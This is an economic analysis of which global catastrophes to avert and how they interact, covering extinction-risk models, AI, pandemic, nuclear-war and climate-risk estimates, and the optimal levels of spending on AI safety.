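A cheap prevention can make an expensive one worthwhile. Suppose that removing the first hazard requires a 5% tax and removing the second requires a 45% tax. Removing only the second would be worse than doing nothing, since it would leave a future worth 27.5. Removing only the first would leave one worth 47.5, and removing both would leave one worth 50, even if the taxes add up to 50%.

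### Competing causes of death

Health economists had already studied the same problem for individual people. They start from the fact that "an individual cannot die twice", as Dow, Philipson and colleagues put it in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (1997). Someone who will die of heart disease at 60 gains nothing from a treatment that delays a cancer death from age 70 to 80. The cancer treatment becomes valuable if a doctor can also treat the heart disease.

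People should therefore spend money only on preventing the most immediate causes of death. Dow and colleagues conclude that people will invest in their health so as to even out the risks from different causes. A public programme against one disease then also gives people more reason to protect themselves against other causes of death, because they expect to live longer.

Governments and international organisations usually evaluate health programmes such as measles vaccination or malaria prevention only by their effect on the targeted disease. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argue in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* that this may significantly underestimate a programme's overall effect when several causes could each end a person's life.

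Fwu-Ranq Chang, an economist at Indiana University, built on the 1999 article and looked for conditions under which such health investments are complements. If those conditions fail, some of the investments may become substitutes.

A person's survival is closely analogous to humanity's, but one difference affects the calculations. When a person dies, other people live on and new ones are born, so a society can count on a long future even though each of its members will die fairly soon.

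### How large the risks have to be

The strength of the interaction depends on how large the risks are. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, study a simpler, single-period case in which humanity must survive several independent risks. The chance of surviving them all is the product of the separate chances. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the first chance to 9% does more good than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% rather than 3.2%.

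Suppose each chance of survival rises linearly with spending. Let s be the chance of surviving a risk with no spending, and a the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance. Elga and colleagues prove that society should start with the risk with the lowest ratio of s to a. It should spend on that risk until its ratio, with s updated for the spending so far, equals the next lowest, and then divide further spending between those two risks.

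For example, suppose humanity has a 40% chance of surviving one risk and a 60% chance of surviving another, and spending the whole budget on either would raise that chance by 30 percentage points. The best plan spends five sixths of the money on the first risk and one sixth on the second, which brings both chances to 65%. This evens out the risks, as in the theory of competing diseases. Humanity then has a 42.3% chance of surviving both, only slightly better than the 41.3% chance under an equal split.

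In experiments with 2,072 people, Elga and colleagues found that participants spread money too evenly across risks. In the first experiment, each person divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks in several problems. According to a simple model fitted to their answers, people gave about four fifths of the right weight to how much the money could reduce each risk, but only about a quarter of the right weight to the chance of surviving it. The pattern persisted when the problem was worded differently.

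The study's remedy is to show decision-makers complete plans, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one. Martin and Pindyck's rule for consumption catastrophes requires the same procedure because it also scores whole sets of projects.

Many of the problems in the experiments gave humanity almost no chance of survival. In an online discussion of the study, a commenter pointed out that humanity's chance of surviving all three risks in the example problem was below 0.1%, and argued that real risks are small enough that we can simply add the reductions. Elga largely agreed, and noted that the philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. When all the risks are very close to zero, the interaction between them makes very little difference.

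Elga also calculated how the advantage of reducing the larger risk grows with the size of that risk. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small increase in the first raises the chance of surviving both by 10% more than the same increase in the second. If the first chance is 80%, the advantage is about 24%.

The hazards in the illustration had a large effect even though each was only 1% a year, because a hazard of that size amounts to a 63% risk over a century. Over a long future, the effect depends on how large the hazards are compared with the discount rate. If each hazard in the illustration were 0.1% a year, society would give up 8.3% of yearly value to remove one while the other remained, and 9.1% to remove the other afterwards. If the discount rate were also 0.1%, the figures would return to 33% and 50%. So when the yearly risks are small, people who give the distant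 future almost full weight still have to take the interaction seriously, while someone who discounts at 2% or more can mostly ignore it.

### Fixed amounts and fixed proportions

Thorstad doesn't discount the future at all, so the interaction is strongest in his argument. He argues against philosophers who think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. (Existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, but his model treats every such event as extinction.) He argues that high risk usually makes prevention less important, though it may seem to do the opposite.

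In his basic model, which comes from Ord, each century of human existence has value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity survives the present century, it gains that century and whatever follows, with a total expected value of v/r. If r is 20%, that is only five centuries' worth of value.

Suppose a programme removes a fraction f of the risk in this century and has no effect on later ones. It raises the chance of survival by fr, so it is worth

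fr × v/r = fv.

Halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, the programme is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is likely to be short, and these two effects cancel out.

If the programme instead lowers the risk by a fixed amount x, it is worth xv/r, which falls as r rises. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth half a century when r is 2%, but a twentieth of a century when r is 20%.

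Which comparison is right depends on the programme. Closing half of the laboratories that work on dangerous viruses might halve the risk of a leak, whatever that risk is. A system for deflecting asteroids removes a fixed amount of risk, because a higher estimate of the risk of war doesn't change how often asteroids strike.

It also matters which risk is high. If pandemics account for a tenth of the total risk, halving them is worth 5% of a century. If pandemics turn out to be twice as dangerous as people thought, the figure rises to about 9%. If all the other risks turn out to be twice as large instead, it falls to 2.6%. (These figures simply add the risks within a century.) The case for reducing a particular extinction risk is therefore weaker when the other risks are high, but not when that risk itself is high. Thorstad's conclusion is about the total risk, so it doesn't capture this difference.

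In this model, even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human existence. Thorstad considers several changes that might raise this figure. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv/r, where v is the value of the first century and r is the risk per century. A 10% reduction is then worth half a century when r is 20% and 50 centuries when r is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5 and almost 50,000 centuries. Growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but it also means that high risk reduces that value by a larger factor.

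Cutting the risk in every future century, not just this one, is worth

[f / (1−f)] × v/r.

With r at 20%, a permanent 10% reduction is worth about 0.56 centuries and a permanent 90% one is worth 45. The value grows faster than the reduction because each cut makes the next one more valuable. Few programmes could have such lasting effects, and Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will still be reducing risk in the very distant future.

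### If the danger passes

Thorstad thinks the best reply to this argument is that risk may be high now but low later, in which case society would be protecting a long, safe future. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a high-risk period a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power.

Suppose the risk is r per century for N centuries, and then drops permanently to a much lower level. Let V be the value of the future once the danger has passed. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

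fv[1 − (1−r)^N] + fr(1−r)^(N−1) × V.

The first term is never more than one century, so when the total value is large, almost all of it comes from the second term. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by 10% when r is 20%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
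| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The text of Thorstad's article gives 160 centuries for a danger lasting two centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16. The value is large only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. In Thorstad's analogy, a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend should spend heavily on getting through it, but a person with the same chance every day for a year will almost certainly die before the year ends and would do better to enjoy the time left.

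A short period of danger also restores the intuition that a higher risk deserves more attention. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries when that risk is 20%, and only 2 when it is 2%. But cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about the same whatever the present risk is if the danger ends with this century, because no dangerous centuries follow to shorten the future.

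Much therefore depends on whether risk will fall. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting this weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but neither says much about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk by so much. Greater unity, for instance, would make governments care about everyone, not only their own citizens. But several countries contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity could lead their governments to give survival at most twenty times as much weight as they do now.

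Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a larger share of their income on safety. Under some conditions this drives the risk of catastrophe towards zero. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, whereas most people who think the risk is high blame new technology, which produces safety as well as danger. For example, a system that could deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer that others pay.

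These objections show that a safe future isn't assured, but not that it is unlikely. Thorstad also leaves out the possibility that artificial intelligence could end the period of danger, because he thinks it raises too many separate questions for one article.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, argues from the uncertainty. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. It adds that even if the risk never changes, it could be far lower than people assume. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has suggested that Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high.

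Someone who finds both figures equally credible should average the expected lifespans they imply, not the risks themselves. At Stern's 0.1% a year humanity lasts 1,000 years on average, and at Ng's 0.01% it lasts 10,000. The average is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. Uncertainty about the risk therefore makes the expected future longer than the average risk would suggest, and makes cutting the risk by a fixed amount more valuable. It doesn't change the value of a proportional cut in Thorstad's basic model, where the level of risk cancels out.

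### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a conclusion similar to Thorstad's by modeling how people discount the future. In their model, each person faces a yearly risk m of dying, and humanity faces a yearly risk M of extinction. A person who cares only about their own life multiplies the value of each later year by (1−M)(1−m), so the two risks count equally.

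For someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, the discount factor becomes 1−M if births exactly replace deaths. Individual deaths no longer affect discounting because the family carries on, but extinction still does because it ends every family. The same factor applies to society as a whole in the long run. Growiec and Prettner also consider a gene's point of view. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so reproduction only partly offsets individual deaths, while extinction again counts in full.

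People who acknowledge a higher risk of extinction should therefore become more impatient and less willing to invest in the future. Growiec and Prettner conclude that they also have less incentive to prevent extinction, which may help explain why societies spend so little on prevention. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for cases where people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk.

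This exception covers much more than they suggest, because people would pay for prevention only if they expected it to reduce the risk. The model derives discount rates and doesn't include a decision about prevention, but the formula for w given earlier does. The table uses a discount rate of 1%, a single extinction hazard and permanent reductions.

| Extinction hazard | w to remove all of it | w to remove half of it | w to remove one percentage point |
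|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2% a year | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| 4% a year | 80% | 40% | 20% |

As the hazard rises, society would give up more to remove all or half of it, but less to remove a fixed amount. The paradox therefore holds for measures that reduce the hazard by a fixed amount and for measures against any other long-term problem.

It also has some force when prevention is slow. If a programme needs 50 years before it reduces the risk, humanity has about a 61% chance of surviving long enough to benefit when the hazard is 1% a year, and a 37% chance when it is 2%. A higher risk is a reason to prefer programmes that work quickly, but not a reason to do nothing.

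Growiec and Prettner point out that these calculations depend on people's beliefs about the risk, and that beliefs about an event that has never happened are highly speculative. Governments that ignore extinction risk may be acting as if it were zero. If so, impatience caused by fear of extinction can't explain their neglect.

### Extinction risk alongside other catastrophes

Society faces extinction risks and ordinary catastrophes together, and the two affect the value of prevention in opposite ways. In the consumption model, the expected utility of later dates shrinks towards zero at a rate of A, which is δ + (η−1)g − ΣL. An extinction hazard multiplies the utility of date t by the chance of surviving until then, e^(−ht), so the rate becomes A + h. The benefit of averting an ordinary catastrophe is then

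B_i = L_i / (A + h).

Other consumption catastrophes lower the denominator, but an extinction hazard raises it and so makes prevention less valuable. With η at 2 and all seven threats on the list, A is 0.0264 and L for the mega-virus is 0.005. An extinction hazard of 1% a year raises the denominator to 0.0364, which lowers B from 0.189 to 0.137 and w from 15.9% to 12.1%. With η at 4, the same hazard lowers w from 30.9% to 23.2%.

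A hazard of 1% a year is very high. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If all of that risk were of extinction and spread evenly over 80 years, the hazard would be about 0.23% a year, which would lower w for the virus only to 14.8% when η is 2.

If nothing can be done about an extinction hazard, it has the same effect on which ordinary catastrophes to avert as an equal rise in the time preference rate δ, so the earlier results for different values of δ still apply. When η is 2, adding a 1% hazard to a δ of 2% gives the same best set as a δ of 3%, so society should stop averting bioterrorism.

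### Why life needs a positive value

The formula for B is correct, but the welfare formula it is based on can't yet be used to value survival. That formula gives extinction a utility of zero, which is higher than the negative utility it gives the living, so extinction counts as an improvement. With η at 2, the hazard raises total welfare from −37.8 to −27.4.

The remedy is to add a positive constant b to the utility of every living person, large enough to make life better than death. Martin and Pindyck note that Hall and Jones did this in a 2007 study of spending on health, where death gives a utility of zero. Welfare becomes

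W = b/(δ + h) − 1/[(η−1)(A + h)].

Averting the virus changes only the second term, so the first cancels out of the calculation of w, and the figure of 12.1% doesn't depend on b. Removing the extinction hazard changes both terms, and the value of doing so depends heavily on b.

We can choose b using the value of a statistical life. With η at 2 and s at 7, the earlier formula gives death a utility of −8 at today's consumption. Setting b to 8 raises the utility of death to zero and gives a living person a utility of 7. Society would then give up 76% of its consumption to remove an extinction hazard of 1% a year. If s were 2, b would be 3 and society would give up 51%.

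This way of setting b assumes a view about population ethics, because it counts in full the years of life that extinction would prevent, and most of those years belong to people who haven't been born. People's choices about dangerous jobs show how much they want to go on living, but they aren't evidence about whether it is good for new people to exist. Someone who doesn't count those years in full will put a lower value on preventing extinction, even if they accept every estimate of the risk.

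Preventing extinction and averting an ordinary catastrophe are also complements, but preventing extinction adds more to the value of averting the other catastrophe than the reverse. Removing the extinction hazard of 1% a year raises w for the virus from 12.1% to 15.9%. With b at 8, averting the virus increases the welfare gain from removing the hazard by only about 2%. This second effect is small because averting pandemics keeps future people from being poorer, while most of what they would lose through extinction is their lives.

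Some threats belong in both terms of the formula. Suppose one mega-virus in a hundred would kill everyone, an average of one extinction every 5,000 years. An analyst can split the virus into an ordinary threat and an extinction hazard of 0.02% a year. With η at 2 and b at 8, society would give up 23.2% of its consumption to avert both parts, compared with 15.9% if the virus could never end humanity. With b at 3, it would give up 18.3% to avert both parts.

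## A portfolio of AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

Martin and Pindyck's 2015 list of seven threats doesn't include AI, and they set nuclear war aside as much less likely than the threats they included. Applying their rule to AI and nuclear war alongside pandemics and climate change therefore extends their paper and requires new inputs. Forecasters and economists have since published several estimates, but these measure different things, such as the chance of ten million deaths or the yearly loss in dollars. The rule uses an arrival rate (λ), an average loss of consumption and a prevention cost (τ) for each threat, so the estimates have to be converted into these terms.

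AI should be entered in the portfolio twice. AI harm that leaves survivors belongs in the selection rule with the other catastrophes, while the chance that AI ends humanity is an extinction hazard (h).

### AI catastrophes short of extinction

A Delphi study asks experts the same questions over several rounds, so that they can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if current practice continues. With practical safeguards, only five were above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

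A 10% chance over five years implies a λ of about 0.02. The size of the loss is much harder to infer. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and $100 billion is only about 0.1% of world output. Most events above that threshold might be too small to matter here, or their damage might not last. The calculation below assumes an average lasting loss of 5%, which is a guess. Losses of 1% every nine years would impose the same yearly burden.

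### The chance that AI ends humanity

Estimates of extinction risk from AI differ by far more. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper put an adapted version of the question to an audience at Harvard. Their median answer was between 40 and 60%, but they had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

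Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects estimates from individual researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's estimate implies a yearly hazard of at least 1%, and Williams's implies about 40%. The survey's median of 5% would be only about 0.1% a year if the risk were spread over 50 years.

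Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a cautious figure, a 1% chance of extinction that is settled once, at the end of the next decade. Spending x on safety reduces the risk to

r(x) = (1−φ)r₀ + φr₀ × e^(−αx),

where r₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could remove, and α is how well the money works. Jones sets φ at one half and chooses α so that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable risk. Society gives up consumption for ten years in return for a better chance of living through the decades that follow. Jones values the remaining life of an average American at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption per person, and gives no weight to future generations.

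The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The optimal spending is high because a 1% chance of losing something worth 180 years of consumption is an expected loss of nearly two years' consumption. The United States gave up about 4% of output during COVID-19 in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

| Change to Jones's baseline | Best share of output to spend each year |
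|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk settled after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also drew the main inputs at random ten million times, with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The average best share was 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the draws, but zero in a third, when the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline, the first dollar of spending is worth about three times its cost, so making it five times less effective would bring the best share down to zero. Jones had to assume a value for this effectiveness, which nobody has measured. The finding that large spending can be justified without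 counting future generations is better supported. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *Longtermism's Limited Role* about catastrophes in general, including nuclear war and pandemics.

Jones's spending lasts ten years, whereas τ is a permanent tax. With η at 2 and the discount rate used below, giving up 15.8% for ten years lowers welfare as much as a permanent tax of about 5%, and giving up 1% for ten years lowers it as much as a permanent tax of about 0.3%.

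Actual spending is far below any of these figures. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an anonymous forum post, converts Jones's results into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States and judges current spending to be over a thousand times too low. That would put it somewhere below $1.5 billion. (The post's upper figure looks too small, since 8% of American output is about $2.3 trillion.)

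### Pandemics

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates how often to expect pandemics of each size. It draws on a study of 476 epidemics since 1600, which found that the mix of small and large epidemics has stayed fairly stable. The paper takes that mix from the long record but the overall frequency from only the last 20 years, to reflect modern medicine. By this estimate, the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 is about 1% a year.

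By one estimate, the world's expected loss from pandemics is $712 billion a year, counting deaths, lost output and lost schooling. Deaths account for 73% of it. Halving the assumed frequency of pandemics lowers the estimate to $356 billion, and discounting at 2% a year instead of 4% raises it to $2.1 trillion. The baseline assumes that no pandemic can be more intense than the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza. Without that limit, the expected loss is about $1.5 trillion, roughly half of it from pandemics worse than any in the data.

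Other researchers expect more frequent pandemics. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite a forecast by Madhav and colleagues that two or three pandemics per century will be at least as severe as COVID-19, and that respiratory diseases will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan's baseline implies only about 240,000 deaths a year. Martin and Pindyck's mega-virus, which kills 3.5% of people every 50 years on average, implies more than 5 million.

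The calculation below uses the middle estimate. If 2.5 million deaths a year come from one pandemic every 50 years, each kills about 1.5% of the world's population. With a life worth seven times lifetime consumption and η at 2, that is as bad as a fall of about 10% in everyone's consumption. (The multiple of five from the 2015 paper would give about 8%, which leads to the same best set.)

The cost estimates are even further apart. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan propose spending $60 billion at once and $5 billion a year afterwards on factories and supplies, so that the world could vaccinate 70% of its people within six months of a new virus appearing. At their discount rate of 4%, this costs about $7.4 billion a year, less than 0.01% of world output. Martin and Pindyck assumed that averting pandemics would cost 2% of consumption. But the vaccine programme would reduce the damage from pandemics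 rather than avert them. Its net gain over waiting until a pandemic starts is a little over $500 billion, about 6% of the $8.4 trillion that Glennerster, Snyder and Tan expect the next serious pandemic to cost. The table of inputs therefore keeps 2% as the cost of averting pandemics completely.

### Nuclear war

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of the American public said 10%. Spread over 20 years, these are yearly rates of about 0.26%, 0.05% and 0.5%. Martin and Pindyck's reason for leaving out nuclear war looks weak, since the yearly rate they assumed for a climate catastrophe,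 0.4%, isn't far above the experts' rate for nuclear war.

The size of the loss is again uncertain. Ten million people are about 0.12% of the world's population, and their deaths are as bad as a fall of less than 1% in consumption. A 2022 forecasting tournament covered a much worse event, in which nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity. Experts put the yearly risk at about 0.11%, and superforecasters put it at 0.05 to 0.06%. The superforecasters' estimate for this far worse war is as high as the later group's estimate for one that kills 10 million, so at least one of the two estimates is probably wrong.

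The calculation assumes an average loss of 25%, which is about as bad as the deaths of 5% of humanity. The experts' forecasts suggest that this is too low, because together they imply that about two in five nuclear catastrophes would kill at least a tenth of the population. Matching that share would require lowering β from 3 to about 1.6. This would more than triple nuclear war's utility-loss rate when η is 2 and make expected utility undefined when η is 3.

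The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, and that six policies together would halve it. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* adds that respondents thought a promise never to use nuclear weapons first was less important.

The experts also thought that $500 million would raise the chance of the network being set up from 15% to 25%. Multiplying these medians together suggests that the money would reduce the risk by about 2.5% and prevent at least 12,500 expected deaths before 2045, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' answers imply about 1,200 deaths prevented, at $420,000 each. Both costs are below the $1.3 million that Glennerster, Snyder and Tan use as the worldwide value of a life. Removing the whole risk, however, might require disarmament.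 The calculation assumes a cost of 2% of consumption, which is a guess.

### Climate change

The climate inputs are Martin and Pindyck's figures from 2015, the oldest of the four sets. The arrival rate λ might be as low as 0.001 instead of 0.004, and the loss could be anywhere from 10 to 30%. Martin and Pindyck also acknowledge that the arrival rate is more likely to rise over time than to stay constant. The inputs cover only a sudden catastrophe and leave out the gradual damage from warming, which is a large part of the case for cutting emissions.

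### How AI might change the other risks

AI could make pandemics more likely by helping people build biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts expected the risk to rise substantially if language models passed certain tests of ability. If AI caused one extra pandemic of average size per century, the added burden would be slightly larger than the whole burden assumed below for AI catastrophes.

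AI could also speed up the search for vaccines, but discovery wasn't the main delay in the COVID-19 pandemic. About two years passed between detecting the disease and producing enough vaccine for 70% of the world. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan attribute most of that time to expanding production after approval. Faster discovery will therefore help much less unless factories are ready.

The most worried participants in the nuclear study often mentioned new military technologies. One common fear is that AI will make missile submarines easier to find, which could tempt a country to strike first. But the median participant didn't expect more detectable submarines to change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. AI might also worsen climate change through emissions from its electricity use, or lessen it by making clean energy cheaper. The experts in the Delphi study count environmental harm among the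 risks of AI.

An analyst has to avoid counting the links between these risks twice. A pandemic that starts with an AI-designed virus should be counted under either AI or pandemics, and preventing it is a side benefit of AI safety only if the pandemic programme would have failed to stop it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* helps to separate the two, with separate questions about catastrophes from any source and those that AI directly causes.

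### The sixteen sets

The table gives one illustrative set of inputs. The growth rate (g) and the rate of time preference (δ) are both 2%, η is 2, and each τ is the cost of averting that threat completely.

| Threat | λ | β | Average loss | τ | w | B/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, short of extinction | 0.02 | 19 | 5% | 1% | 3.2% | 3.25 |
| Pandemics | 0.02 | 9 | 10% | 2% | 6.9% | 3.62 |
| Nuclear war | 0.0025 | 3 | 25% | 2% | 3.6% | 1.81 |
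| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 4 | 20% | 4% | 3.8% | 0.95 |

The utility-loss rates add up to 0.0062, so A is 0.0338. The four threats form 16 possible sets, and the next table gives the score V for each.

| | Neither nuclear war nor climate | Nuclear war | Climate | Nuclear war and climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor pandemics | 1.000 | 1.016 | 0.998 | 1.013 |
| AI | 1.023 | 1.038 | 1.019 | 1.033 |
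| Pandemics | 1.052 | 1.067 | 1.047 | 1.061 |
| AI and pandemics | 1.074 | **1.088** | 1.068 | 1.080 |

Society should avert AI catastrophes, pandemics and nuclear war, but not climate change. Averting those three is as good as a permanent 8.8% rise in consumption, compared with 8.0% for averting all four. The screening procedure gives the same answer without the table, because climate change fails the one-at-a-time test and each of the other threats clears its highest possible hurdle.

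With these inputs, the hurdle would change the decision on climate only if averting the catastrophe cost between 3.3 and 3.8% of consumption. If it cost less, society should avert it along with the other three, and if it cost more, averting it would fail even the one-at-a-time test.

### Changing one input at a time

Averting AI catastrophes, pandemics and nuclear war is worthwhile at every value of η in the next table. Only the decision on climate changes.

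| η | B/K for climate | Hurdle set by the other three | Should society also avert climate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.08 | No |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.14 | No |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.30 | No |
| 3.5 | 1.55 | 1.58 | No |
| 3.7 | 2.28 | 2.10 | Yes |

When η is 1.5, 3 or 3.5, averting the climate catastrophe passes the one-at-a-time test but fails the hurdle. It qualifies when η is 3.7, mainly because nuclear war's assumed tail is then close to the limit, which makes A small and every benefit large. From just below 3.9, the model has no solution. If λ for climate is 0.001, the catastrophe isn't worth averting at any η in the table.

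Averting AI catastrophes stays in the best set until it costs 2.9% of consumption, about three times the assumed figure. Above that, society should avert only pandemics and nuclear war. Spending at the level of Jones's baseline, equivalent to about 5% of consumption forever, would therefore be worthwhile only if the reduction in extinction risk is also counted.

AI catastrophes drop out of the best set if their yearly arrival rate, λ, is below about 0.007, which is a 3.4% chance over five years. However high λ goes, raising it doesn't change the decision on the other threats. A higher λ lowers A, which makes averting the other threats more valuable, but it also raises their hurdle in the same proportion, because society averts AI catastrophes in every case. If nobody could avert AI catastrophes, they would remain as background risk, and society should avert the climate catastrophe too if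 AI catastrophes came more often than about once every eight years.

Background risk from threats outside the portfolio has a similar effect. If the five other threats on Martin and Pindyck's list were also present and nobody averted them, averting climate change would narrowly clear its hurdle.

AI could also change which catastrophes are worth averting by raising growth. When η is above 1, faster growth makes protecting future people's consumption less valuable because they will be richer. If AI raised growth from 2% to 5% a year and nothing else changed, averting nuclear war would no longer be worth 2% of consumption. At 10% growth, only pandemics would be worth averting. These results include only the harm that enters the selection rule, and richer people would also have more to lose from extinction.

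### Adding the extinction hazard

If the hazard from AI, h, lasts forever and nothing can reduce it, it acts like a higher discount rate. A hazard of 0.1% a year lowers w for pandemics from 6.9% to 6.7%, and a hazard of 1% a year lowers it to 5.4%. The best set of catastrophes to avert stays the same in both cases. Nuclear war drops out of the set only when h exceeds 2.4% a year, which is a 21% chance of extinction every decade.

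A danger that passes quickly, as in Jones's model, has even less effect on the other decisions. In the extreme case, the risk is settled immediately and scales down the welfare from every policy by the same factor, so the ranking of the sets doesn't change.

But h does change the value of AI safety. Suppose society has averted pandemics and nuclear war and faces an immediate, one-time extinction risk of 1% from AI. The table shows the highest permanent tax worth paying for a programme that averts AI's lesser catastrophes and removes some of this risk. As before, b is 3 if a life is worth twice lifetime consumption and 8 if it is worth seven times that.

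| Share of the extinction risk removed | Highest tax, b = 3 | Highest tax, b = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Half | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| All | 7.0% | 14.4% |

If the extinction risk were 10%, close to Hubinger's lower bound, halving it would justify a tax of 21% or 43%. If it were 0.1%, the tax would be between 3% and 4%, hardly more than for the lesser catastrophes alone. These figures count the lives of future people in full, unlike Jones's. They would be higher if society also removed other extinction risks, because reducing one such risk makes reducing another more valuable. Jones thinks this matters little as long as the other risks are small.

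### Which inputs decide the answer

The last table shows the highest tax worth paying to avert each threat when society averts the other threats in the best set. It leaves out extinction and changes the estimate for one threat at a time.

| Threat | Assumed τ | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, short of extinction | 1% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Pandemics | 2% | 0.8% | 6.5% | 12.9% |
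| Nuclear war | 2% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 7.5% |

For AI, the low estimate is an average loss of 1% and the high estimate is a λ of 0.1. For pandemics, the low estimate follows Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, with a λ of 0.01 and an average loss of about 3%. The high estimate is the mega-virus. For nuclear war, the low estimate is the superforecasters' forecast and the high estimate is the American public's. For climate change, the low estimate is a λ of 0.001 and the high estimate is an average loss of 30%.

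Every threat is worth averting at its high estimate but not at its low one. The hurdle matters little by comparison when η is 2. The one-at-a-time test would raise the central figures by only 7 to 14%, to 3.2, 6.9, 3.6 and 3.8%. An analyst with another month would learn more by studying the severity of AI catastrophes or the superforecasters' reasons for doubting the experts than by refining the treatment of how the four projects interact. That would change at higher values of η, where the hurdle rises quickly.

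Cheap, partial measures remain justified across these ranges. Even with the low estimate for pandemics, the vaccine programme's benefit is about seven times its cost, while its hurdle is at most about 1.1. The crisis communications network passes an ordinary cost-benefit test with either the superforecasters' or the experts' figures. How much to spend on AI safety is much less certain, because it depends on the probability of extinction and on how far money can reduce it, and published estimates of that probability differ by a factor of hundreds.
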